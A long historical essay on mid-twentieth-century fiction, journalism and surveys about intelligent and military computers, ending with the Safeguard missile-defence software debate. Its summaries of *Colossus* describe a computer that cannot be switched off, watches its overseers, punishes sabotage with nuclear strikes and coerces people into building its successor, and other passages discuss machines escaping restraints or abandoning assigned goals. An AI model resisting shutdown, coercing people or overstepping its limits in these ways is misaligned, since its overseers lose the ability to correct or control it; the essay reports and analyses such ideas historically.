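Selection needs only three things: machines that copy themselves, copies that differ slightly, and differences that affect how many further copies each machine makes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an island has 1,000 ordinary crabs and one that is a little quicker at collecting metal. Each night the number of ordinary crabs doubles, while the number of quick ones triples. The ratio of quick crabs to ordinary ones then grows by half each night, so after *n* nights the quick crabs' share of the population is

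1.5ⁿ / (1.5ⁿ + 1,000).

| Nights | Quick crabs' share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 5.5% |
| 17 | 49.6% |
| 25 | 96.2% |

The shares come out the same even if some crabs break down each night, as long as both kinds lose the same proportion. The population as a whole has changed in under a month, though nobody designed or selected the quick crab and no single crab learned anything.

Cookling planned the copying and the competition, and left the later designs to the process. This could produce solutions that no engineer would think of, but selection favours whatever makes more copies, which may have little to do with what an army wants. A crab that wrecked tanks but copied itself slowly would die out, while one that stole metal from other crabs, or from the engineer's stores, would spread. To breed a weapon, Cookling would have to arrange the island so that only military usefulness led to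 more copies. That is at least as hard as writing the scoring rules for Wiener's war game, and Larque Press's description makes clear that the engineer is not capable of it.

Wiener later kept the evolution of machines apart from his warning about war, but Dneprov had already put the two together.

### How typical these stories were

Marcia Ascher, who taught mathematics and physics at Ithaca College, listed 28 stories and novels in *Fictional Computers and Their Themes* (1962), an article for the trade magazine *Computers and Automation*. She found that machines turning on their makers was an old theme. In Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), people destroy their machinery after a philosopher suggests that it may evolve a mind and replace them. In a 1926 pulp story, a metal brain builds 300-foot giants to conquer the world.

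She thought that by 1962 this was no longer a major theme. Most newer stories were about human responsibility: who makes the decisions, what people use the computer for, and how carefully they instruct it. In one, a small omission from a program throws a railway into confusion. She suggested that computers made poor rebels because they usually could not move, and that Isaac Asimov's "Laws of Robotics", which forbid a robot to harm people, had encouraged writers to treat robots as obedient servants.

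Her survey probably understates the fear. It covered computers but not robots, which would exclude "Second Variety", and it came before Dneprov's story was available in English and before Jones published his novel.

A few of the stories Ascher described come close to the subject. In George Price's "The Maker of Computing Machines" (1957), an inventor builds a series of computers that can pursue goals, judge their own success and change those goals. The computers invent terrible weapons, and he realises that the next series will also need benevolence. He tells his son that they need not destroy the present series because the machines will destroy themselves. Ascher read this as an allegory, with the computers presumably standing for people. In Arthur C. Clarke's "The Pacifist", a designer adds a circuit that makes a computer answer military problems with insults. The military users never ordered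 this behaviour, but a person put it there, as Samuel would have expected.

Ascher worried more about decisions than rebellion. She argued that once someone has written the program and settled which questions and facts matter, the decision may be "merely a last obvious step". She was answering the common claim that the computer only gathers and analyses information and leaves the decision to a human being. Her argument usefully corrects the distinction between advice and command in air defence. SAGE's officers chose which aircraft to attack, but they chose from tracks the computer had prepared.

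She also quoted an August 1961 editorial from her local newspaper, which reassured readers who feared that machines would take over the world by saying that "one can always pull out the plug", though the computer in Jones's novel has no plug.

### Why the government gives Colossus control

Jones published *Colossus* in 1966 and set it in the 1990s. Hachette Australia says he was a naval commander in the Second World War, but SF Encyclopedia's *Jones, D F* reports this only as a claim. There is no sign that he had worked with defence computers.

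In the novel, the President of the "United States of North America" gives control of the country's nuclear missiles to Colossus, a computer deep in the Rocky Mountains. Charles Forbin, who leads the project, doubts that a machine should have absolute military power, but the President is happy to be rid of the burden. His government believes that a logical, unemotional and impregnable computer will make the world safer, and it makes the transfer irreversible. Kirkus Reviews (1967) quotes the novel's claim that "no human being can touch Colossus" once it has started.

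Having no off switch is more sensible than it sounds. If the President kept one, a Soviet agent who reached it could disarm the country, and so could a Soviet government that frightened the President into using it. The worry about agents is reasonable in the novel, because one of the senior programmers turns out to be a Soviet spy. Without a switch, retaliation no longer depends on one person's nerve or loyalty. But this reasoning holds only if Colossus does what its builders expect, and without a switch they cannot correct the mistake if it does not.

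### The first signs that it exceeds its design

Colossus soon announces that the Soviet Union has a similar computer, called Guardian. In the 1970 film, American intelligence has noticed a large Soviet project but doesn't know what it is. When someone asks Forbin how Colossus worked out that Guardian exists, he says that Colossus "may be built better than we thought". This is rather weak evidence of a machine going beyond its specification, since finding hidden enemy systems is a reasonable task for a defence computer.

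Colossus then asks to communicate with Guardian. According to Hachette Australia's description, Forbin is troubled because Colossus "shouldn't be able to ask at all". He agrees anyway, since talking to Guardian seems compatible with defending the country. This is one of the more believable moments in the plot, because an unplanned ability that helps with the assigned job looks like good engineering, and nobody has much reason to stop it.

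How Colossus acquires the ability is much less clear. According to a blurb on BingeBooks, it learns to think independently of its programmers and processes data over a hundred times faster than they had expected. Learning of the kind Samuel's checkers program did could improve its judgement, but changing some stored weights would not make the same machine run a hundred times faster. Either Colossus found shorter procedures for its own work, which is a form of redesign, or Forbin's team had badly underestimated what they built. Kirkus Reviews describes the two machines as capable of "free thought", a phrase that doesn't explain how they became capable of it.

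### The link with Guardian

The two computers begin by exchanging elementary mathematics. In the film, they start with statements as simple as 2 × 1 = 2, which amuses the people watching. Soon they are exchanging theories that no human knows, faster than people on either side can follow. Each government worries that its computer is giving away military secrets, and they agree to cut the link.

Both computers demand that the link be restored. When the leaders refuse, each machine fires a nuclear missile at the other's country and will not intercept the incoming missile until the link is back. In the novel, the leaders give in and the computers destroy both missiles, though the explosions still kill thousands of people. In the film, Colossus stops the missile aimed at Texas, but the other missile destroys a Soviet oil field and a nearby town.

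In 1962 Good hoped that a link much like the one between Colossus and Guardian would lead to world government. In a sense it does in the story, where the two computers merge, govern the world and end war between nations.

Good wanted the United Nations to control the combined machine, whereas in the novel nobody does. Jones's machines cooperate very well and do not deceive each other. This defeats both governments, because each had relied on its machine to oppose the other's, and after the merger neither side has a machine of its own. The two versions closely resemble each other, but there is no evidence that Jones knew Good's essay.

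### Why the builders cannot turn it off

In the film, Colossus has its own nuclear reactor and sits behind a radioactive moat. Its designers intended these defences to stop saboteurs, but they also prevent the designers themselves from cutting the power or getting in.

Forbin's side tries to disarm the missiles under cover of routine maintenance. Colossus monitors Forbin through cameras and microphones, so he and a colleague, Cleo Markham, pretend to be lovers to get some privacy and pass messages. The plan fails in both versions. In the novel, Colossus detects the sabotage, sets off the damaged warhead in its silo and fires a Soviet missile at Los Angeles. In the film, it detonates two missiles as a punishment. Earlier in the film, programmers try to overload Colossus with a doctored test program, and it has them executed.

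Wiener and Good both worried about the judgement of the person who could turn the machine off, but Forbin knows he should turn Colossus off. He can't, because it has no off switch and it controls the missiles. If the leaders refuse an order, Colossus may destroy a city at once, while if they obey, they lose only a little more freedom. They can therefore find it sensible to give in every time and still lose all their freedom.

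Colossus then orders people to build a more advanced computer, on the Isle of Wight in the novel and on Crete in the film, where half a million inhabitants will have to leave. Its growth now follows the process Good described, except that Colossus gets what it needs for its successor by threatening people.

Samuel would have asked where a machine gets the will to do any of this. SF Encyclopedia's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* describes it as developing "ambitions of its own", and Colossus does tell Forbin that people will come to love it. If Colossus acts from ambition, Samuel's objection is strong, because the story doesn't explain where the ambition came from. But Colossus could also be pursuing the goal its builders gave it, which was to prevent war. It has prevented war, and in its broadcast to the world it offers "the peace of plenty and content, or the peace of unburied dead". That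 is close to the literal-minded wish-granting Wiener feared, and it would require only great ability and a badly chosen goal.

Colossus is dangerous because it works too well, and nothing in the plot depends on a false alarm of the kind real warning systems produced.

### A machine that loses interest

Lem published the first part of *Golem XIV* in Polish in 1973 and the complete book in 1981. In the 1985 English collection *Imaginary Magnitude*, the work consists of invented documents, including a foreword, instructions, two lectures by the computer and an afterword. The foreword, supposedly written in 2027, starts with real history before moving to invented events. It calls ENIAC, the American computer of the 1940s, "a primitive nerve ganglion", then covers IBM's business machines and the Pentagon's interest in RAND's forecasting methods.

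The Pentagon builds a series of ever more capable computers to help with warfare, ending with Golem XIV and Honest Annie. According to Cannonball Read (2021), a book review site, the machines keep evolving by themselves and lose interest in the purpose they were built for. Honest Annie stops communicating with her makers and apparently becomes more powerful than anyone had imagined. Golem turns to philosophy and lectures to human audiences.

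The Pentagon planned and paid for the increase in intelligence, but it did not plan the machines' further development or loss of interest. Redesign, with some learning, is probably a better description of these changes than evolution, the term used in the summary, because individual machines change themselves. The Golems do not compete with one another as Dneprov's crabs do.

Golem is also the clearest case of a machine whose aim changes, because it abandons the job it was built to do. Dick's claws go on killing people as their makers intended, and Colossus can be read as carrying its instructions too far. Wiener had raised the possibility that a machine's aim could change in 1954, with his example of a chess machine that had no fixed constraints.

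Greater intelligence would not necessarily have this effect. A machine that became better at strategy might simply continue doing it, unless it could also revise its aims and had some reason to do so. In Lem's version, Golem fails as a weapon for the Pentagon, but, contrary to the usual fear, people have less to fear from its views on war than from those of a machine that agreed with the Pentagon.

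### Readers, audiences and influence

None of these works reached enough readers to explain a widespread fear by itself. "Second Variety" first appeared in *Space Science Fiction*, a specialist magazine, in May 1953. Dneprov's story reached English readers only in 1968, in *International Science Fiction* and a Moscow publisher's anthology. Author Wars' *The Island of the Crabs* also lists a 1970 Random House anthology and a later paperback. The story appeared in an American school textbook in 1974, according to Schlock Value's *“Crabs Take Over the Island” by Anatoly Dnieprov* (2021), whose reviewer had never heard of the author. Hardly anyone in the English-speaking world could have read *Golem XIV* before 1985.

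*Colossus* did better with reviewers. Kirkus Reviews praised its precision and assurance, and the *New York Times* called it horrifying. The novel led to a Canadian radio play in 1972 and sequels in 1974 and 1977.

The film failed commercially. It cost about $2 million and opened in one New York cinema in May 1970 as a test, without publicity, taking $7,473 in its first week. Universal withdrew it, then reopened it in Los Angeles in August under a longer title, *Colossus: The Forbin Project*. In October it played on 37 New York screens and took a disappointing $150,000. The cinemas tracked by the trade paper *Variety* reported a total of $308,828, which excludes other cinemas but is still very poor for a film of that cost. Critics liked it more than audiences did, and in 1971 it was nominated for a Hugo, a leading science fiction award.

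The computer manufacturer Control Data Corporation reportedly lent the production $4.8 million worth of equipment for free, with its name prominently displayed on each piece. If so, the company did not expect a film about a computer enslaving the world to put customers off. *Variety* reported that Universal was selling the film as "science-fact".

There is no good evidence that any scientist, officer or official of the period cited these four works in a decision or a technical argument. Computing people did read fiction about computers. Six of the stories on Ascher's list had appeared in *Computers and Automation* itself, and she urged her colleagues to take such writers seriously as critics. But this shows only a general interest in the genre, and most of the four works were not yet available to her when she wrote. Good's advice to Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey* is a clearer link between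 a scientist and fiction, but in that case the ideas passed from the scientist to the film.

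## What magazines told the public and what the public believed, 1950 to 1971

Few people saw *Colossus* in the cinema, but millions read the large American magazines, which covered intelligent machines every few years. *Time* ran a cover story on a Navy computer in January 1950 and reported Wiener's lecture ten years later. *Fortune*, a business magazine, examined research on machine intelligence in October 1964, and *Life* described a robot called Shakey in November 1970.

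Burck's *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964) reduced the public's fears to three. The first was that computers might cause mass unemployment. The second was that they might become so intelligent that they left most people in a humiliating, inferior position. The third was that their neat answers might tempt people to stop making important decisions, including moral ones, for themselves. Burck thought the third fear would not matter if the second came true, because a machine with more brainpower would also have better judgement. Wiener's war game is a reason to doubt this, since a machine can be very good at reaching a goal that nobody really wanted.

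### A Navy calculator on the cover of *Time*

*Time*'s cover of 23 January 1950 showed the Harvard Mark III dressed as a naval officer, with the caption "Can Man Build a Superman?", according to History of Information's *Artzybasheff Anthropomorphizes the Harvard Mark III*. Harvard built the computer for the Navy's weapons bureau, the Bureau of Ordnance, and delivered it to a proving ground in Virginia that March.

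Time's story *The Thinking Machine* reported that some scientists expected such machines to affect mankind more than atomic energy would. The machine it described took in numbers and instructions, looked up figures in tables, kept intermediate results and printed the answer. It stored numbers as magnetised dots on spinning aluminium cylinders. It was 250 times as fast as Harvard's first large computer, from 1944, but nothing in the description suggests that it could learn.

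Time reported that nearly all existing computers did "nothing but military work" and that Harvard was already building the next one for the Air Force. Scientists outside government could use only one large machine, IBM's in Manhattan, for $300 an hour.

But the dangers Time described had little to do with weapons. Wiener predicted automatic factories and a second industrial revolution that would devalue the human brain. Unnamed "philosophical worriers" suggested that computers might develop wills and desires, like the robots that turn on their makers in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* The story ended with a future in which people specialised in serving the machines, which might rule "without seeming to rule". All three of the fears Burck listed had therefore appeared in print 14 years earlier.

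Howard Aiken, who ran the Harvard laboratory, provided most of the reassurance. He expected computers to take over intellectual drudgery, as power tools had taken over digging and reaping. He admitted that computers showed, in rudimentary form, every attribute of human thought except imagination, which he could not define. When asked whether the machines would rule, his young engineers joked that they blamed a machine as a responsible person when it behaved badly, but called it a tool built by clever humans when it worked well.

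Some of the supporting anecdotes made ordinary faults sound like signs of a mind. An IBM engineer said his computer hated to wake up in the morning, because it made errors until it had warmed up. Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories described a Manhattan telephone exchange that behaved erratically when it was overloaded during the war. Engineers found nothing wrong with it, and it recovered when the load fell. They could not explain its behaviour, but the exchange had become worse at its job, so the story was hardly evidence that machines would grow more capable by themselves.

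Other publications responded with alarm or ridicule. United Newspapers Magazine Corporation's *Here Come the Robots!* (1950) described a new ten-ton Harvard calculator, probably the same machine, as part of an "invasion". The Saturday Evening Post's *You're Not Very Smart After All* (1950) told readers that these robots "merely count and measure", and reported that Aiken became furious when anyone suggested they could think.

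### A Soviet reply

The cover story also drew an attack from the Soviet journal *Literaturnaya Gazeta* on 4 May 1950. Time's *A Letter From The Publisher, Jul. 3, 1950* (1950) called the attack a "splenetic, windy attempt" to discredit the Mark III's mechanical brains. The letter also noted that a similar machine had appeared in the American comic strip *Steve Canyon*, in a plot involving a traitor.

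*Time* was describing criticism of its own article, so its account is better evidence of the Soviet journal's hostility than of its argument. The hostility did not extend to computing in general. According to the *Saturday Evening Post*, *Pravda* had recently announced that atomic energy and computing machinery were the two top priorities of Soviet research. The Soviets could consistently want such machines and object to a magazine that presented one as a superman in naval uniform. One hostile article does not show how Soviet newspapers usually portrayed American military computers, and neither report suggests that anyone in Moscow expected those computers to improve themselves.

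### Jobs

Unemployment was probably the most familiar of the three fears in the early 1960s. The Rough Type blog post *The machines are taking over* describes a *Life* feature from spring 1961 whose title warned that computers already outdid man at his work and might soon outthink him. The feature's writer, Warren R. Young, thought the American economy was approaching "the point of no return" in its reliance on computers. He expected them to take over work in engineering and finance as well as in factories, and to make middle managers obsolete.

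Burck quickly dismissed this fear on the grounds that computers would help the economy keep growing. Some figures in a later magazine essay, *Computers aren't so smart, after all* (1974), supported him. Businesses and governments had installed nearly 200,000 computers in the 1960s, yet output per hour of work had grown no faster than in the 1950s. If machines had been replacing workers on a large scale, we would expect faster growth.

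### Machines that might outthink people

*Time* headlined its 11 January 1960 report on Wiener's lecture "Revolt of the Machines". A revolt requires a will, which Samuel denied that machines had. The headline also fits poorly with Wiener's strongest argument, in which a machine causes a disaster by carrying out its orders. But Wiener was partly responsible for it, since he had begun by recalling Samuel Butler's prediction that machines would dominate people. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* says that the press coverage presented him as a new and better-educated Butler.

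Wiener had tried to give newspaper readers a more precise version in 1949, when the *New York Times* asked him for an essay on the machine age. He warned that machines would do what we asked, "not what we ought to ask them to do". By Freethink's account, the editor rejected two drafts, then asked for the first one back so he could combine them. Wiener declined, and the *Times* did not publish the essay.

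Burck gave the fear of inferiority much more space than *Time* could, and talked to people on both sides. Samuel repeated that people would have to show a machine how to change its own rules or design a better machine. He added that teaching it to do so took more intelligence, or at least more understanding, than the machine would then display. His own checkers program fits this claim poorly. He taught it to beat him because he understood how to search and how to adjust a formula, not because he understood checkers better than the machine did.

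He allowed one possible exception, a machine as complex as the brain, which might act independently of people. He thought building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. In support, Burck estimated that even at 5 cents for each brain cell and 1 cent for each connection, an artificial brain would cost more than a billion billion dollars.

This figure does not follow from the others in the article. Burck wrote that there were 10 billion cells, each connected to 100 others on average and sometimes to as many as 10,000. The cells would then cost $0.5 billion, and the total cost would depend on how many connections each cell had.

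| Connections per cell | Total connections | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 trillion | $10.5 billion |
| 10,000 | 100 trillion | about $1 trillion |
| 10 billion (every other cell) | 100 billion billion | about $1 quintillion |

The estimate was apparently based on connecting every cell to every other one. With Burck's own average number of connections per cell, the parts would cost about a hundred-millionth as much, roughly a tenth of the $100 billion that Good thought such a machine might cost. Samuel's other point was much better and still offered reassurance. Nobody knew how the brain's connections were arranged, so nobody could have wired the parts together correctly at any price.

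Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, of the Carnegie Institute of Technology, were far more optimistic. Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, and with three years left he told Burck that he stood by his prediction. He and Newell also described how a computer might become creative. Several programmers, working independently over a long period, would give it a very large program. The computer would take in a wide variety of information and change its own program in response to experience. Its behaviour might eventually become complex enough to produce "effective surprise", even in its creator.

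This comes close to describing how a computer could develop capabilities that nobody planned. The program learns, modifies itself and has grown too large for any one author, and it is meant to produce surprising results. Newell and Simon offered it as a way to match Beethoven or Dostoevsky, not as a warning, and admitted that no computer had come near either. Burck objected that such a machine might produce expensive nonsense, a reasonable concern given the computer-generated verse about squatting toilets printed in the same article.

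### Leaving decisions to the machine

The third fear concerned military computers most directly, and it did not require the machines to be especially clever. The psychologist Ulric Neisser told readers of *Fortune* that he was worried because computers did not think as people did. If they did, he wrote, they would be no more frightening than people. A human decision maker should do the right thing even when something unexpected happens, but a computer could be relied on only in situations that its programmer had anticipated. Neisser thought this hardly mattered in technical work, where success is easy to define, but mattered a great deal in military and moral decisions.

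Burck also summarised a recent article in *Science* by David L. Johnson, of the University of Washington, and Arthur L. Kobler, a Seattle psychologist. They argued that a computer's tidy conclusions help people escape responsibility. For example, a computer might plot the best highway route from physical measurements, and nobody would ask whether the road would be ugly. They also worried that military systems would react too fast for the people nominally in charge to make decisions.

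Burck thought the warnings one-sided. He wrote that they came from "supposition and extrapolation" instead of experience, and that they assumed people would take the worst possible course. Still, he thought only fools would ignore them. He was reassured mainly by competition, which gave businesses a strong reason not to leave their judgement to a machine, because a company that did so would be vulnerable to smarter rivals.

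C. M. Cade argued the opposite about governments two years later, predicting that competition would force nations to hand their policy over to machines. Both could be right, because a business finds out fairly soon whether its decisions are losing money and can change its methods, while a missile defence may wait decades without facing the attack it was built for, so its owners can neglect a flaw without suffering for it. Burck noted that businesses now used most computers, a large change since 1950, but this made his argument less relevant to military ones. His only comment on those was that military and computer experts were already studying the problems caused by speed.

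He also said little about who paid for the research. He described the perceptron without saying that the Navy funded it, and named Lincoln Laboratory and the RAND Corporation without saying that both worked for the Air Force. A reader of *Time* in 1950 would have had a better idea of how closely the machines were tied to the armed forces.

Some researchers thought the discussion put the blame in the wrong place. Robert Fano directed Project MAC, MIT's effort to build a computer system that more than a hundred people could use at once. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a *U.S. News & World Report* feature of February 1964, he compared a computer to a knife, which can be a tool for eating or a weapon. He said that trying to stop computers was like trying to stop a river, and that it was more sensible to build dams and control the flow. The knife comparison did not address Neisser's worry that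 computers would take over part of the decision to use them, which a knife cannot do.

### Shakey

By 1970 the most alarming predictions in the press came from people at Project MAC. Darrach's *Life* article *Shaky, the first electronic person* (1970) reported them alongside an account of a robot at the Stanford Research Institute in California. ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, sponsored the robot, whose name is usually spelled Shakey.

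Shakey was a box on wheels with a television camera, a range finder and touch sensors, and a computer in a nearby room controlled it. During Darrach's visit, a scientist typed an instruction to push a block off a platform. Shakey rolled down a corridor, using the baseboards as a guide, and looked into one room after another until it found the platform in the fourth. The platform was a foot high, too high for Shakey to climb on its wheels, so Shakey found a ramp on the other side of the room and pushed it against the platform. One corner did not touch, so Shakey closed the gap, then drove up the ramp and pushed the block off.

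The computer first divided the camera's picture into light and dark areas. It treated a sharp boundary between them as an edge, and used a few edges to guess what an object was. Another part of the program represented the room in mathematical formulas and worked out a series of actions to reach the goal. An executive program then sent commands to the robot's six motors. If someone moved the platform in the meantime, Shakey looked for it and tried again.

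This demonstration was impressive because the person at the keyboard supplied only a goal and Shakey's program worked out the steps. But a machine can plan like this without improving its ability to plan. Shakey had a vocabulary of about 100 English words, and its computer held some 7 million bits, less than a megabyte. Darrach wrote that Shakey could learn facts and learn by solving problems, but that neither it nor any other program could learn from reading a book as a person does. Nothing in his description suggests that Shakey could redesign itself.

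Most of the dangers in the article therefore involved machines that did not exist. Darrach described two routes to them. In one, a machine with ordinary human intelligence would start to educate itself and surpass people within months. In the other, a computer that could write programs would lead to one that could design a more intelligent computer, "and so on indefinitely". This second route is close to Good's intelligence explosion, though Darrach did not mention him. His best evidence for it was the work of Joshua Lederberg and Edward Feigenbaum at Stanford, who were teaching a computer to write its own programs for solving chemistry problems. People had given the computer the rules for doing this, so Samuel would have seen it as an example of what he had predicted.

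The article suggested that the need for efficiency and speed might force the Department of Defense to hand over more and more of its planning to machines. Darrach warned that a computer in charge of nuclear defences could destroy humanity if it ever rated its own efficiency above its ethical obligations. He wrote that the computer would not need malice to do this, since it might simply find a way around its restraints.

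Minsky, who worked at Project MAC, explained why people might be unable to unplug such a machine. He said that switching off the system that defends a country is "like cutting off its food supply". He thought the Soviet Union was only about three years behind, and would have the United States at its mercy if the machine were switched off. Unlike Good's scheming computer or Colossus, this machine would not have to do anything to protect itself, because the country would be too afraid to switch it off.

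The researchers offered very little reassurance. Minsky and Papert said that people had to solve the problem of control before putting computers in charge of anything essential. But Minsky said he had warned the people at the Pentagon, which paid for most of the research, "again and again", and that they did not seem to understand. Another researcher, Ross Quillian, told Darrach that if people and machines ever came into conflict, he would be loyal to intelligent life in whatever form.

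### What Minsky predicted

The article's most famous passage attributes to Minsky the prediction that in three to eight years a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human being and be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. The machine would then educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and have "incalculable" powers a few months after that. Minsky reportedly said later that Darrach had misquoted him.

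An earlier interview supports him on the timetable. In 1964 he had told Burck that computers would be smarter than people in many ways in thirty years, or by about 1994. The prediction in *Life* put an even more capable machine between 1973 and 1978. But he might have become more optimistic in the six years between the two. He had also told Burck that a computer able to hold a reasonable conversation might be ten years away, or five if researchers worked hard, so he was not always cautious about dates.

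Darrach was careless about other things. He called Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that a checkers program could beat all but a few of the world's best players, four years after Samuel's program had lost all eight of its games against two of them. He reported that Mac Hack, MIT's chess program, would probably "master the masters" in four or five years. *Computers aren’t so smart, after all* describes about five games against Mac Hack, which became too easy to beat. The program was good at quick exchanges of pieces, so the writer kept the position quiet and waited for it to attack recklessly.

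But Darrach had checked the prediction with other researchers. He reported that many thought Minsky's dates were wishful and suggested 15 years instead, but that all agreed such a machine would come. If he reported them accurately, misquoting Minsky would have distorted the timetable more than the general picture of what researchers expected. Minsky had also said something similar about machines gaining power earlier, when Burck quoted him as expecting an era that would "quite possibly be dominated by intelligent problem-solving machines".

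By 1978, nobody had built a machine like the one predicted. To show what was difficult at the time, the 1974 essay describes the Post Office's best address-reading machine, which cost $800,000, could not read handwriting and successfully handled 5 per cent of the mail.

### What the surveys found

Magazine articles show what editors thought would interest readers, and readers may enjoy a frightening story without believing it. Two national surveys are better evidence of what the American public thought.

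Robert S. Lee conducted a survey in 1963 using 3,000 personal interviews. He described it in the trade magazine Datamation in December 1966 and published a fuller academic account in 1970. According to the Datamation summary, the public was uneasy about the computer's "purported ability to think". Lee therefore found that something like Burck's second fear existed outside the magazines a year before Burck wrote about it.

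Lee distinguished two sets of beliefs, that computers were "beneficial tools of mankind" and that they were "awesome thinking machines". These labels are quoted in *A survey of attitudes toward computers*, an article about a later Australian survey. Lee found that the beliefs were independent, so people who held one were no more or less likely to hold the other, although the article makes them sound like alternatives. For example, if 80 per cent of people thought computers useful and 40 per cent found them awesome (both figures are invented), 32 per cent would hold both beliefs, and only 8 per cent would be in awe of computers without also thinking them useful.

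This helps explain how the public could read about machines taking over and still accept more of them every year. Someone might find an air defence computer uncanny yet be glad the Air Force had it. People could also feel uneasy about a machine that seemed to think without expecting it to disobey, let alone redesign itself. We cannot tell from the survey whether the magazines caused the unease, although most people in 1963 had never used a computer and must have got their impressions secondhand.

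*Time* and AFIPS, a federation of American computing societies, ran the second survey together in 1971. It is almost certainly the "major national attitude survey" summarised in *Public Believes Computers Make Life Better But Expresses Major Concerns* (1972), a short report in an engineering magazine. A majority of Americans thought computers were making life better, but the survey also found serious concern in several areas. The computing societies had an interest in a favourable result, though they also published the unfavourable findings.

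A smaller survey from 1975 suggests what people had in mind. Creative Computing (1976), a magazine for computer hobbyists, collected answers from 843 people and compared them with the 1971 results. People had become more optimistic in most areas, but not about the databanks that held their credit records. The respondents came from two heavily computerised places, so they may not have been typical of the country.

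In the same survey, 92 per cent of adults agreed that a person cannot escape the influence of computers, according to Creative Computing's *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (1976). Anyone who received a computerised bill could have agreed with this, so the figure alone is not evidence of dread. Nearly half thought that computer predictions influenced elections, more than a third that computers dehumanised society to some extent, and about a quarter that they took more jobs than they created. Job loss, Burck's first fear, evidently worried only a minority by then. The worries about credit and elections concern what organisations do with computers, and people could hold them without believing that a computer had ideas of its own.

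*Computers aren't so smart, after all* said that much of the public nevertheless credited computers with powers they would not have until well into the next century. It cited no survey but gave a plausible explanation. When researchers called a program intelligent, they meant that it could do one more thing that people do, such as prove a theorem, but the public took the word to mean that the machine had a free and independent mind. Minsky was making a claim about brains when he told *Life* that the brain was just a computer made of meat, but many readers probably took it as a claim about computers.

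## Missile defence software and programs nobody understood, 1969 to 1976

In 1969 Americans publicly debated whether to let a computer fire nuclear-armed missiles at an incoming attack. The critics, many of them programmers, feared that its program would be so large and hard to test that nobody could say what it would do in a war. Hardly anyone in the dispute expected the computer to think or learn. In 1976 one of the critics, Joseph Weizenbaum, made a similar complaint about large programs in general, and two researchers published figures on how one large program had grown.

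### What Safeguard had to do

On 14 March 1969, President Nixon announced Safeguard, an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system designed to shoot down incoming warheads. The Johnson administration had planned an earlier version, Sentinel, mainly against the small missile force it expected China to build. Nixon's version would have up to twelve sites. The first two, in Montana and North Dakota, would guard the silos of Minuteman, the Air Force's land-based nuclear missile. The full system was also meant to protect the population from a light Chinese attack or an accidental launch. Spinardi (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard*, a history based on the Nixon archives, calls Safeguard a compromise between officials who disagreed about its main purpose.

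Safeguard had two kinds of interceptor, both with nuclear warheads. Spartan would attack incoming warheads above the atmosphere, up to about 100 miles high, and the faster Sprint would attack those that got through. The radars steered their beams electronically, so they could follow many objects at once. The program had to turn the radar signals into tracks, pick out the warheads from the decoys and work out where each would land. It then had to choose an interceptor, guide it and detonate it at the right moment, perhaps while other nuclear explosions were blocking the radars' view of part of the sky.

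A long-range missile takes about half an hour to arrive, but the last part of the flight is very quick. Suppose a warhead travels at 7 kilometres a second and comes down at an angle of 25 degrees. From 160 kilometres up, roughly the top of Spartan's range, it has about 380 kilometres to go and lands in 54 seconds. From 40 kilometres up, where only Sprint could reach it, it lands in about 14 seconds, or slightly longer because the air slows it. Nobody would have time to look at its track and discuss it, as SAGE's officers could with a bomber.

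### Why nobody could test it properly

Daniel McCracken, who had written several programming textbooks, wrote to *Computers and Automation* in July 1969 to look for allies. He asked readers to imagine an airline reservation system that had been tested for five years on made-up data. Its first 20 real customers then all turned up unannounced, and it had to serve them in seven seconds without a failure. He also saw little point in building a missile defence that was less than 90 per cent effective.

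A 90 per cent success rate is a demanding standard for a system whose parts must all work. If radar, computers and weapons fail independently, each must work about 96.5 per cent of the time to meet it. A programming error could be worse than an independent failure, because the same error might affect every interception at once.

By August, McCracken was chairman of Computer Professionals Against ABM, a group of about 150. Its executive committee included Weizenbaum, a professor at MIT, and Paul Armer, who had argued in 1960 for more tolerance of research on intelligent machines. The group compared Safeguard to a computer that would take over the whole country's air traffic control at some unspecified moment, without a trial under real conditions or a period of running alongside the old system. The group thought even air traffic control would be easier, because Safeguard's task was more complex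 and nobody could define it exactly.

The task was hard to define because the enemy would choose the number of warheads, the timing and the decoys, and would try to surprise the programmers. A program could therefore match its specification and still fail. Engineers could fire single interceptors at single targets, but they could not stage an attack by hundreds of warheads. A 1963 treaty also banned them from exploding nuclear interceptors in the air or in space to see what happened to the radars. The Harvard Crimson had made the same objection in April, reporting that nobody could ever test the system's reliability in conditions close to a nuclear attack.

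J. C. R. Licklider, who had run ARPA's computing programme, made the case at more length in his 1969 essay *Underestimates and Overexpectations*. He argued that a missile defence would face ever more complicated problems and that nothing short of nuclear war could test it adequately. These difficulties make each other worse, because programmers would have to change the program whenever the Soviet Union introduced a new decoy, and each change could add errors that only a real attack would expose. The ordinary programs that Licklider had complained about in 1960 could halt when something unexpected happened, but a missile defence program would have to handle it in less time than a person takes to read an error message.

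Later evidence from ordinary software supports him. Belady and Lehman (1976), in *A model of large program development*, studied IBM's OS/360, the operating system for many of the company's large computers. They found that releasing a new version inevitably led to the discovery of new faults, because customers used it in ways that the testers had not. They concluded that releasing software early enough prevents hidden faults from building up. Safeguard could not benefit from this, because its first real use would be against a nuclear attack.

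Computer Professionals Against ABM also worried that the short warning time would give the computer "virtually all of the decision-making power" over whether to fire. The computer might fire when there was no attack, because of a programming error or a misread harmless object. The interceptors' own warheads might then destroy American cities, or another country might mistake the launch for an attack. Safeguard came close to Wiener's push-button war, in which no person would have time to intervene, but its missiles were defensive and its program did not learn.

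### The defenders' reply

When the former astronaut John Glenn called the ABM a "false hope" because nobody knew whether it worked, Nixon asked whether Glenn had known that the first space shot would work. Nixon was right that engineers often have to build things without being certain they will work. But a country that has just lost its missiles or its cities may not be able to learn from the failure and try again, as a space programme can after a failed launch.

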